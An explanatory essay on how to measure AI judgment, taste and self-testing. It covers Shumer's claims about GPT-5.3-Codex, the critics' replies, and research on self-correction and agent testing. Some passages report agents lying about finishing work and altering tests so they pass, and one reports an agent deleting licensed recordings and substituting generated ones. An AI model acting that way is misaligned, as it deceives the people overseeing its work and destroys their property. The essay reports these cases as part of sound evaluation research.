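# Do AI models now exercise judgment, taste and self-testing, and how can this be measured?

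## What is being claimed, and what do the words mean?

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. Developers also run these models as agents. The model issues a command, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model issues the next command. This can go on for hours. Many measurements of agents' abilities use tasks with a definite answer, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. Much skilled work has no such answer, as when an engineer chooses between two designs that would both run, or an editor decides which of two accurate paragraphs is better.

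Judgment, in a sense that researchers can measure, is choosing well among options when no rule or quick check settles the matter. Taste is telling better work from worse when several pieces are all correct, and producing the better kind. The idea that AI models now have judgment and taste reached a mass audience in February 2026 through two texts by Matt Shumer, co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes AI writing tools. On 5 February, he published a review of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model OpenAI released that day. His essay "Something Big Is Happening" followed on 10 February. Two days later it had 73 million views on X, according to *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), though X's counts are not always reliable.

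### What Shumer reported

In *My GPT-5.3-Codex Review*, Shumer (2026) calls judgment the model's most important advance, ahead of speed and raw intelligence. As evidence, Shumer reports that when a prompt leaves out details or decisions about a program's structure, the model fills the gaps with assumptions "shockingly similar" to the ones Shumer would have made. The model also tests its own work. With access to Railway, a service that hosts web applications, it changes the code, puts the new version online, opens the live address, checks the server's logs for errors, and repeats this until the application works. Shumer reports that this succeeds "almost every damn time" and that a couple of runs lasted more than eight hours.

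*Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), Fortune's shortened version of an essay for general readers, describes asking an AI agent for an app in a few plain sentences and then leaving the computer. According to Shumer, the agent writes the code, opens the app, clicks through the buttons, changes anything whose look or feel it doesn't like, and reports back only when the app meets the agent's own standards. Shumer calls the result "usually perfect". Fortune's version leaves out the passage that made the essay famous among programmers, but *AI and taste* (Reece, 2026) quotes it: the model had "something that felt, for the first time, like judgment. Like taste."

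Shumer's review is one person's impression. Nobody gave the same jobs to a second model or a human developer under the same conditions, nobody counted the failures, and the same person wrote the prompts and graded the results. Shumer mostly compared the model under review with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic replaced with Opus 4.6 on the day the review appeared. Shumer also discloses a recent investment in AgentRelay, the product used in the review's tests of several agents working together.

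The two texts also differ on how much the human contributes. In the essay, Shumer describes an outcome and walks away. In the review, Shumer writes "extremely detailed prompts" and defines test cases before letting the model run, and advises readers to do the same, because with tests the model becomes "a different class of tool". An agent that keeps working until a set of tests passes is showing persistence and skill at finding faults, but whoever wrote the tests has already done part of the judging. Shumer also admits weaknesses that count against the essay, because they appear in work where taste would matter. The model's visual styling is worse than that of Opus or Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and it makes "poorly thought-out decisions" when it designs prompts and other agents, some of which it broke. The review therefore supports a narrower claim than the essay does, that the model makes good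 choices in software engineering, most reliably where a test can confirm them.

### Where an agent's choices come from

Shumer used a model inside a harness, the software that gives every agent's model its tools, memory and standing instructions. OpenAI's guide for developers who build their own harness for the Codex models recommends starting from its standard prompt. It lists the most critical parts of that prompt as those on autonomy and persistence, exploring the codebase, using tools, and the quality of what appears on screen. Some of what looks like initiative or an eye for design may therefore come from instructions an engineer wrote. A fair comparison of two models has to use the same harness for both, or at least report which harness each one used.

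After a model has learned from text, developers train it further by reward, a method called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method suits checkable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a program can score quickly and reliably, without anyone reading the millions of attempts. Examples are writing code that has tests and writing a mathematical proof that a proof-checking program can verify. This is a good reason to expect fast progress in programming, but also a reason for doubt about taste, which is harder to score than code that has tests.

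The boundary is not fixed. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, saw a clear increase from one model generation to the next in training that uses screenshots to improve the styling of web pages. Earlier training had relied on running tests. Shumer also offers an explanation based on training, arguing that the internet is full of human judgment, that AI companies are paying heavily for more data on judgment and taste, and that a model can learn whatever the data contain. This is plausible, but it also implies that a model would absorb the prevailing taste of its sources, which may or may not be good.

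Reward is known to strengthen whatever raises the score, including behavior that defeats the purpose. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, by Mowshowitz, includes a report from Christopher Ehrlich, a user who had the model translate the original code of the 1989 game SimCity into a language that runs in a browser. The model succeeded after four days with very little steering, but Ehrlich warned that it, like all the others, will still "lie about finishing work" and change tests to make them pass. As an outside check, Ehrlich used a small program that fed arbitrary inputs to both the old code and the new, and the agent had to continue until the two consistently gave the same output.

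An agent can revise its work using feedback from the model itself, from tools or from people. The model may notice something it missed when it rereads its output, but rereading adds no new facts. Tools add facts, such as an error message, a failed test or a screenshot of the page. People can say what they want, which neither the model nor the tools can fully supply. Shumer's loop uses all three, since Shumer provides the tests, the server provides the logs, and the model decides when the app is good enough. If the finished app is excellent, we can't tell from the anecdote which source was responsible.

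OpenAI's own demonstration similarly mixes human and model contributions. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) illustrates long-running work with two games that the model built and improved over millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). The human input was a set of stock messages chosen in advance, such as "fix the bug" or "improve the game". These gave almost no information about what was wrong, so the model had to find that out itself. But they also kept it working after it would otherwise have stopped, so the demonstration doesn't show whether it could have judged when to stop.

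### The objections

Pedro Pavón, who teaches AI law, raises the most fundamental objection. In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, he argues that "judgment" here means only that the model made design decisions Shumer liked, which is a subjective reaction rather than an empirical finding. He adds that Shumer, a founder who evaluates AI tools for a living, is about the least representative user there is and has a commercial interest in conveying urgency.

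An example shows why Pavón's first point matters. Suppose a user picks the better of two designs 70% of the time, and a model makes the same pick as the user in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, exactly one of them is right, so the model's own accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Scoring by agreement also penalizes a model that is better than the user, since every case where the model is right and the user is wrong counts as a miss. A model can also match users by following convention. If eight developers in ten would choose the same database for a small web application, a model that always names that database will match a given developer eight times in ten without considering the project. Shumer also does not report writing down a choice before seeing the model's, and a sensible decision that is already on the screen can easily look like the one you would have made.

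The user's preference is the standard for some decisions, such as the colour scheme of Shumer's own app. But whether the app leaks its customers' data doesn't depend on preference, and if the model and the user agree that it is secure, they may only have missed the same flaw.

The software developer Manton Reece doubts that the preference AI is supposed to match exists at the start. When he begins an app, he does not know where it will end up until he has built and thrown out several versions, which takes weeks or months. AI could build a version alone, but not the one he wants, and no initial prompt can fix that because nobody fully knows yet what the product should be. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI can turn a single request into the finished product, but a weaker one to using agents at all, since Reece accepts that they speed up each round.

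In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for language models, points out that Shumer gives no data on how often the latest systems build a complex app without error. Shumer also relies on a chart from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but doesn't mention that it measures the length of task a model completes half the time. Marcus cites the journalist Kelsey Piper, often an optimist about AI, whose coding agent deleted recordings of English speech sounds that she had permission to use and replaced them with generated ones, all subtly wrong. He adds that an earlier model of Shumer's did not live up to the claims made for it.

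Two of Marcus's remarks give reason for caution about user reports. He cites another METR study, in which programmers sometimes believed they had become much more productive when they had become less so. He also quotes a friend, a skilled programmer who, like Shumer, has given an agent a description and left it to work. The friend thinks this makes the tools more dangerous, because people relax when the output looks right. If so, the most impressed users will check the output least and find the fewest faults.

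Other early users disagreed with Shumer on this point. In *GPT-5.3 Codex*, a same-day review with several testers, Shipper and Parrott (2026) concluded that the model still "does what you say, not what you mean", and one of their testers noticed no standout difference from earlier Codex models. Mowshowitz gathered user reports and found that they "robustly disagree". One developer praises it as the first model to push back on his plans, while another finds it too eager to agree so that it can start building. Another says that it takes instructions far too literally, and yet another goes back to the older GPT-5.2 for any job likely to run into ambiguity. A reader of Mowshowitz's post suggested that some models may suit some users better, depending on the user's personality and habits. That would explain why Shumer saw his own decisions mirrored and others did not, and it would make the mirroring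 a poor guide to the quality of the decisions.

Some critics do not dispute the ability. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt...*, accept that AI completes complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed, but object to the essay's alarmed tone and its conclusions about society.

### Why the reports still count

The best reason to take Shumer seriously is that people with different interests and temperaments described a similar jump. Willison (2026), a programmer who tests most new models, has collected their accounts. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Max Woolf, a sceptic about such agents, tried to make them fail by giving them jobs that would have taken him months, but they kept doing the jobs correctly. Paul Ford, who used to run a software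 consultancy and price such work, converted a difficult set of data and estimated that he would once have charged $350,000 for the job.

These people read one another, so their accounts are not fully independent, but one founder's enthusiasm cannot explain them. Even Marcus grants that something changed. They agree on a narrower claim than Shumer's, and they place the change earlier, in November or December 2025, before GPT-5.3-Codex existed. Karpathy describes it as a gain in quality, coherence over long tasks and tenacity. None of the passages Willison quotes mentions taste, and Ford calls the results "flawed, but credible". In at least one of the projects Willison describes, a program for reading web pages, agents checked their work against a large existing collection of tests.

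User reports can also pick up things that benchmarks miss. A benchmark usually reduces performance to one score for correctness, as Interconnects' *GPT 5.4 is a big step for Codex* observes, whereas people who work with agents respond to a mix of correctness, ease of use, speed and cost. For example, the scores that OpenAI published with GPT-5.3-Codex showed uneven gains. The new model reached 77.3% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work through a computer's command line, against 64.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software engineering tasks, the score rose only from 56.4% to 56.8%. On GDPval, where OpenAI scores models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, the model equalled GPT-5.2, at 70.9% wins or ties. The improvement that Shumer felt may have been smaller than it seemed, or it may have been in handling vague requests, which GDPval would hardly measure because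 its tasks are well specified. OpenAI does claim that the new model handles such requests better. When asked for a sales page, for instance, it showed the yearly price as a discounted monthly one without being told to. But OpenAI's examples are two web pages that it chose itself, which is too little evidence to settle the question.

Writers have since made similar claims about newer models. By June 2026 Willison, in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, found it hard to come up with tasks that the newest model could not do. In November Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, saw creativity and judgment in a video that Claude Fable 5.2 made from a single prompt, and added that the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. Understanding the user's intent has also become a selling point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes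 it among the testimonials in Anthropic's launch material. These models are far stronger than the one that prompted Shumer's claim, but the evidence still consists mostly of favorable impressions from expert users.

### Four abilities

"Judgment and taste" bundles together at least four abilities, and a model could have any one of them without the others.

*Correcting one's own errors* means that a model rereads its answer to a question and revises it with no hint from outside. If it has this ability, its revisions fix more answers than they spoil. For example, a model that gets 70 of 100 questions right, then fixes 5 wrong answers and spoils 8 right ones, ends with 67 right. Shumer's texts contain little on this, because the agent nearly always had logs or tests to consult.

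*Testing one's own work* means that the agent runs or views its product and acts on what it finds. An agent that does this should get better results on hidden tests, which it cannot see while it works, than the same agent gets when it may not check anything. Work it declares finished should also pass far more often than work it still treats as incomplete. Most of Shumer's evidence concerns this kind of testing, and so does Ehrlich's complaint about altered tests. Researchers have studied supplied tests and self-written ones separately because it matters who writes them.

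*Judging as experts do.* A model with this ability, shown two finished pieces of work, picks the one experts prefer about as often as another expert would. Experts disagree, so a model's score should be compared with their rate of agreement. If two experts agree on 75% of pairs, 75% is a full score for a model, while guessing would score about 50%. The model should also beat simple rules such as "choose the longer one". In code, some aspects of quality can be counted separately from correctness. Orlanski measured both for several models and found that GPT-5.4 duplicated fewer lines than GPT-5.3-Codex (86 per thousand against 116) and wrote less tangled functions, but passed slightly fewer of the tests (63% against 66%). These quality counts are only a proxy for an experienced engineer's opinion.

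*Choosing well in open-ended work* means deciding well what to attempt, in what order, and when to stop, when nobody has listed the options. The evidence would be results, over many projects, that match or beat those of skilled people with the same time and information. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one case, in which an engineer asked models to land a rocket on the moon in a simulation. An Opus model ran for more than twelve hours without success. Claude Fable 5 first flew a mission that only went into orbit, to collect measurements for the next attempt, and landed within a couple of hours. Planning a simpler trial first is just what a good engineer would do. But this is one run, reported by the model's maker, and success was easy to recognise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the model that impressed Shumer did not reach the company's "High" level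 for AI self-improvement, which corresponds to a capable mid-career research engineer. Researchers have since built benchmarks for research taste, the skill of picking problems worth solving and designing experiments to solve them.

These tests measure what a model does, regardless of whether it "really" has taste. Pavón defines judgment as applying principles to particular circumstances in ways that are sensitive to context and accountable. Accountability depends on law and institutions, and better choices would not make it possible to sue a model or strike it off a professional register. Sensitivity to context, however, can be observed in a model's behaviour. An employer deciding whether to let an agent settle a product's design needs to know how good the agent's choices are and how often they go badly wrong, and can find out without a theory of what, if anything, the model experiences.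 Shumer wrote that the model had taste "or something close enough". Tests can measure how close, provided that the cases are new, because a model that was trained on the experts' verdicts could repeat them without exercising judgment.

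## Can models fix their own mistakes without outside feedback?

Shumer's agent could consult server logs and tests. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision without such help. It matters most in work that nobody has written a test for, which is also where judgment matters most.

### Draft, critique, revision

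The standard procedure comes from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). The model writes a draft, and the software prompts the same model to criticize it by pointing to particular words or lines and proposing a change. The model then uses the task, the draft and the criticism to write a new version. Criticism and rewriting repeat, with earlier drafts and comments kept in the prompt, until the model finds nothing more to fix or reaches a limit, which was four rounds in the original tests. The model gets no extra training and no new facts during this process.

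Madaan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 critique and revise their own work on seven tasks, and report an average gain of about 20 points. That average combines different kinds of score. For dialogue, the score is the share of head-to-head comparisons won, and GPT-4's revised replies won 74.6% against 25.4% for its first drafts. On grade-school mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, GPT-4 moved from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT had commented that everything looked good on 94% of the mathematics problems, so it seldom had anything to revise. When an outside source indicated whether an answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics rose to more than five points.

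Specific criticism improved results in some tasks. When ChatGPT had to rewrite a text to reverse its sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with vague criticism and zero with none. Other gains came from a weak first prompt. One task was to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, and Huang and colleagues noticed that the critique prompt explained this requirement better than the first prompt did. After they moved the explanation into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

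### Finding an error and fixing it

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two other models to answer questions that have a definite answer, review their answers and then answer again. Every model became less accurate. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, probably because the wrong options looked relevant and being asked to review its answer made the model more likely to switch to one of them.

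Earlier studies had found gains on the same tests because the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Revision ended as soon as an answer was right, so it could never make a correct answer wrong. Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect. GPT-3.5's score in mathematics rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when they used this stopping rule, and the gain disappeared when they removed it.

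Tyen and colleagues (2024) split the problem into finding a mistake and fixing it. According to *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026), they found that models can correct an error once someone shows them where it is. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did badly at finding what had gone wrong in its answers in an experiment reported in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou told the model which answers were wrong and made it assign each failure to one of five types. The model attributed 96 of the first 100 failures to formatting, and in many attempts it then repeated the same useless repair until it ran out of tries.

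Fixing mistakes is not easy for small models either. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They showed each model its failed reasoning and the correct answer, then asked it to write itself a hint that did not reveal the answer. When the models tried again with their own hints, accuracy rose by only 4.4% on average.

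Kamoi and colleagues (2024) surveyed the early literature and found, according to the summary in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), that no earlier work had shown successful self-correction from a prompted model's own feedback, except on tasks exceptionally suited to it. Kumar and colleagues (2025) and Ma and colleagues (2025), both cited in Zhang's *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), instead used reinforcement learning to train models to check and correct their own responses. The negative results therefore apply to models merely asked to reconsider, and don't rule out that a model can learn to correct itself.

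### When a second look pays

Let *a* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly at first, *f* the share of its wrong answers that revision fixes, and *b* the share of its right answers that revision breaks. Wrong answers make up 1 − *a* of the total, so revision adds (1 − *a*)*f* and takes away *ab*:

gain = (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab* = *f* − *a*(*f* + *b*)

The gain is positive only if *a* is below *f*/(*f* + *b*). For a model that fixes 30% of its wrong answers and breaks 10% of its right ones, the limit is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. If it starts at 70%, then out of 100 questions it fixes 9 and breaks 7, a gain of 2 points. If it starts at 80%, it fixes 6 and breaks 8, a loss of 2 points. Both rates are the same in the second case, but the model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break. The ratio of *f* to *b* needed for a gain rises steeply as starting accuracy approaches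 100%. A model that is right 95% of the time must fix more than 19% of its errors for every 1% of right answers that it breaks.

Zhang applies the same accounting to 29 open models on three tests, in 82 combinations of model and test. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of them. Two Llama models that each fixed 35% of their wrong answers show why the fix rate alone is a poor guide. The smaller one broke 19% of its right answers on school mathematics but still gained 25.5 points, because only 17% of its first answers were right. The larger one broke just 5% on yes-or-no reading questions but lost 1.1 points, because 89% of its first answers were right. When a model starts with high accuracy, keeping its right answers matters more than fixing its wrong ones. On the same reading questions, Olmo-3.1-32B fixed only 21% of its errors but gained 1.7 points, because it broke only 1.4% of its right answers.

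The two rates vary with the wording of the prompt. Zhang gave eleven models five different instructions to reconsider the same first answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral wording lowered it least, and more forceful requests to switch introduced more errors than they corrected. The rates also change as models improve, since the remaining errors are likely to be the hard ones. Testers can use the formula, but they have to measure both rates again for each model, task and prompt.

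### Reasoning models and the studies of 2026

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, so much of the correction now happens within the first answer. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the partly written reasoning of open models and let them continue. The models often recovered, sometimes by explicitly stating the mistake. Models without training in long reasoning did so too, which suggests that such training strengthens an existing ability. A separate second pass now has fewer errors to correct, but the model has already missed those that remain once.

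*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that models can still improve their answers on a second pass. The study tested five models, from Mistral Large to Gemini 3 Pro, on logic puzzles, hard reasoning questions and word games. The gains were largest on SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must set each variable to true or false so that a long logical formula comes out true. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked by following fixed steps. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on SAT rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it didn't change any right answers to wrong ones. Within a collection of reasoning tasks, revision also tended to help more on those that two other language models had rated as easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65).

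Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.2 points by revising its answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Revision corrected 10.6% of all its answers but turned 9.3% from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, where many clues are acceptable, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower. A model that almost always replaces its first idea shows no sign of weighing it against the second.

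Another approach is to have the model restate the problem before trying again. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have the model set its answer aside and describe the problem in general form, with its variables, its constraints and the type of solution required. The model then uses this description, called a task abstraction, to solve the problem again. The approach raised average accuracy over five tasks from 30% to 54% for GPT-4o-mini and from 34% to 51% for GPT-4o. The two reasoning models made only small gains, from 73% to 78% for o3-mini and from 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1.

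The table shows fix and break rates calculated from both teams' counts. In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers to make 24.

| Model | Task and method | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Change in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT, second look | 76% | 74% | 0% | +17.9 | Stav and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam, critique | 34% | 16% | 27% | +1.2 | Stav and colleagues |
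| GPT-4o-mini | Game of 24, task distillation | 39% | 83% | 5% | +49.0 | Wan and colleagues |
| o3-mini | Game of 24, task distillation | 87% | 85% | 11% | +2.1 | Wan and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Game of 24, task distillation | 85% | 80% | 13% | +1.0 | Wan and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Game of 24, Self-Refine | 85% | 33% | 45% | −32.7 | Wan and colleagues |

GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini fixed almost the same share of their errors, but GPT-4o-mini gained 49 points and o3-mini only two, mostly because o3-mini had few errors left to fix. The last row is harder to explain, because a solution to the Game of 24 can be checked with a little arithmetic, yet a strong reasoning model that criticised its own answers in the ordinary way changed almost half of its right answers to wrong ones. Ease of checking is evidently not enough if the procedure leads the model to rewrite its answers without checking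 them.

Huang and colleagues' objection to Self-Refine also applies to task distillation. The restated problem might have helped just as much before the first attempt, in which case the gain would come from better preparation. The scoring is also in doubt. When o3-mini criticised its answers with a checklist, its accuracy in the Game of 24 dropped from 87% to exactly zero. A model doesn't lose its ability to do arithmetic between two messages, so the revised answers probably no longer had the form that the scoring program expected.

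A program usually extracts the final answer from a model's text. If the text breaks off too early or lacks the expected marker, the program counts the answer as wrong, so a second pass that merely states the answer properly looks like a successful correction. Chen and colleagues separated changes between two readable answers from changes in whether the program could read the answer. They tested 29 combinations of model and task, with models of 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. The largest apparent gain was 14.5 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and newly readable answers accounted for 13.8 of those points.

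To test whether unreadable answers caused the gain, they kept the model's existing reasoning and forced it to finish with a valid answer letter. The gain shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. In the eight combinations where unreadable answers were common, this step closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent gain and the gain among readable answers. Unreadable answers can also make a gain look like a loss. On the same exam, a 2-billion-parameter model lost 5.3 points under prompts that tended to cut answers short, but gained 8.0 under repaired prompts.

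Some real corrections remained. On short trivia questions, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 3 points among readable answers, while the smallest models changed answers mostly for the worse. One limit of the experiment is that the Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode switched off. An exploratory check on two far larger models found no net change among readable answers in any of five tests, but the program could not read between 22% and 49% of the first answers. The experiment's result is a strong reason to recheck other large gains. The 25-point gain of Zhang's smaller Llama model is an obvious candidate, because its starting score of 17% is suspiciously low for grade-school problems.

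Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and models the same chance to revise their answers. One task was to infer from the text of a film review the score, from 1 to 10, that the reviewer had given. When they revised, people cut their error by 17.8% on average, while all five models increased theirs by between 5% and 29%. On multiple-choice mathematics, people improved from 83% to 88% and the models' scores barely changed. Later tests with GPT-5 series models showed the same pattern. The comparison favors people a little because they had more room to improve. Their average error on the film reviews was initially larger than any model's, and even after revision it was larger than the first-pass error of four of the five models.

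A model that checks its solution to a logic puzzle has to do new calculation, which can expose an error even without new facts. Tao and colleagues argue that a model cannot become less uncertain about an answer by looking at its own first attempt, since the attempt contains no outside information. That would be true if the model had already drawn every conclusion the question allows, but real models have not. The new calculation is probably why the SAT results are so much better than those for film reviews, where there is little left to calculate.

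### The same computing, spent differently

Revising an answer takes more computing than answering once. One round of critique takes three calls to the model, and three rounds take seven. The same calls could instead be used to answer the question several times independently, with a program picking the most common answer. This method, called self-consistency, usually beats a single attempt because right answers tend to match each other more often than wrong ones do. To show that criticism itself helps, a method has to beat self-consistency using the same amount of computing.

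Huang and colleagues made this comparison for a method in which copies of a model debate one another. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on grade-school mathematics and a plain vote scored 88.2%. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) extended the comparison to seven methods, testing each against a vote that used the same number of generated tokens. The study used open models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and two sets of 150 mathematics problems. No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. In all 18 comparisons where the model inspected its own output, the method scored below the vote, though only two of these differences remained statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

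In the small models Mirzaei tested, the ability to choose among finished answers, which bears on judgment, improved with size well before the ability to improve an answer. Mirzaei had the model pick the best of eight answers and compared its choice with a vote, which takes the most common of the eight. At 1.5 billion parameters, the vote was better by 8 and 11 points on the two sets of problems. At 7 billion, the difference was 2 points or less and could have been due to chance. Rewriting, by contrast, stayed 4 to 10 points below the vote.

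By contrast, *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 did better when attempts built on one another than when they ran in parallel with the same amount of computing. These models are much stronger than Mirzaei's, so which approach works better may depend on the model's ability. The method also gives more weight to answers the model was more certain of. Althoubi later tested such weighting in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), and none of 280 combinations of method, model and test beat a plain vote.

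When models use reasoning, a large majority vote is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi ran the same models with the reasoning mode on and off, and in all ten comparisons two independent wrong answers were more likely to match with it on. In Ma and Zhang's *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three open reasoning models answered 150 competition problems 16 times each, and the vote was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect judge of those responses could not have corrected most of the failed votes.

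Ma and Zhang then let eight further responses overrule the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. More reasoning by the same model seldom changed the result, and never did when seven of the eight had to agree. Programs that the model wrote and ran did better, but running a program provides outside feedback. A stronger model's responses also helped a weaker one, but using the stronger model alone worked at least as well.

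Majority voting works only when a program can count matching answers. It can't be used on essays or app designs, the kind of work where Self-Refine had its largest gains. A fair comparison for such work would be to produce several versions and choose one, but choosing already requires the kind of judgment being tested.

### Do models overlook their own errors?

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct an error in their own output as readily as the same error in a user's message. Fourteen open models without reasoning training failed to correct the error in their own output in 64.5% of cases on average, although they could correct it in the user's message. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this failure rate by 89.3%. The models were evidently able to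 correct the errors but often did not do so without a cue. Reasoning models often generate such cues themselves, so the 64.5% figure should not be assumed to apply to them.

Real model errors are a harder test than planted ones. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were in general.

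A model may miss its own errors mainly because they seem plausible to it, and less because it wrote them. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) measured how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where zero means guessing. The model scored 1.78 on its own errors, 2.57 on plausible wrong answers that the experimenters supplied, and 5.08 on answers unrelated to the question. A model's own errors are the wrong answers it found most plausible. It would probably miss many of them even if they were attributed to someone else, so removing the label "you wrote this" would probably help only a little.

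*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports results consistent with this. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The same model then reviewed them, either in the original conversation or in a fresh one without that history. It scored 27.1% and 28.6% respectively on a scale that combines errors found with false alarms, and the difference was not significant. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The results should be treated with some caution because Song could not trace all the records of Claude's reviews to raw output and had to exclude one set.

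The most recent models show the same dependence in work with images. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), models had to click on the right place in a picture, and a second call to the same model repeated 64% to 83% of the errors. When disagreement between two calls was treated as a sign of error, a second call to GPT-6.1 caught 4 of its 23 errors, while a call to a different model caught 14. When models reviewed their own lists of what was on a screen, they confirmed false entries almost as often as true ones, and the review brought no improvement. Review did help two of the three models on a second set of images, but the study does not establish why. Twenty-three errors is a small sample, and locating objects is a narrow skill, but these results come from current systems rather than the GPT-4 generation.

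### Do models know when they are wrong?

If a model could identify its wrong answers, it could revise only those, and *b* in the formula would fall towards zero. Zhang tried to approximate this with a small program that used signs of confidence in the first answer to allow or block a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For a coding model on questions about cause and effect, the same approach blocked every useful change, so accuracy stayed at 56.1%, when revising everything would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory. They suggest that some models produce usable signs of uncertainty, but that these signs have to be tested on each task before anyone can rely on them.

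Asking a model whether its answer is right can fail without anyone noticing. One of Mirzaei's methods, Reflexion, retries only when the model judges its own answer to be wrong. The smallest model judged all its answers to be right, so the method never retried. Indirect signals can also mislead. Althoubi found cases in which a high probability for the chosen answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when it was on.

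Fluent self-criticism is also a poor guide to how well a model judges. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to pick out the text by a teenage author, then revealed the answer and asked for an explanation. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, using words such as "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions. When it judged the texts in independent sessions without labels, it was the least accurate of the six and stated the highest confidence.

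On factual questions, a tester can measure guessing by taking the questions a model fails to answer correctly and counting how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. If a model knows 70% of the facts and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, it gives wrong answers to 18% of all questions, all of which it could have avoided by admitting ignorance. A low rate of guessing also has a drawback if the model declines questions that it would have answered correctly.

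## Does testing their own work make agents' results better?

An agent can run its program and learn something it didn't know when it wrote the code, unlike a model that only rereads its answer. Developers now train models to do this kind of testing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* from September 2025 describes GPT-5-Codex, a coding model trained by reinforcement learning to keep running tests until they pass. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described a model that builds a website, checks that every feature works and fixes problems it sees on the screen. Agents clearly test their work, but it is harder to find out how much the testing improves the result.

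### What an agent learns at each step

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to "give returning customers 10% off at checkout". The agent reads the request and the shop's existing code. Both are outside information, but only the request bears on what the owner wants, and it doesn't specify whether a returning customer is someone with an account or someone who has bought something before. The agent assumes that an account is enough and writes the code without receiving any more outside information.

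Next the agent runs the code and gets an error because a function received a date where it needed a number. After fixing that, the agent opens the shop in a browser, logs in with a new account and takes a screenshot. The discount appears, but the new price covers part of a button. The server's log also shows that the payment service refused a request because the live server lacks a setting. The agent uses this information to revise the code, and stops when there are no more errors and the screenshot and log show no problems. But none of these checks concerns the meaning of "returning", so the wrong customers get the discount.

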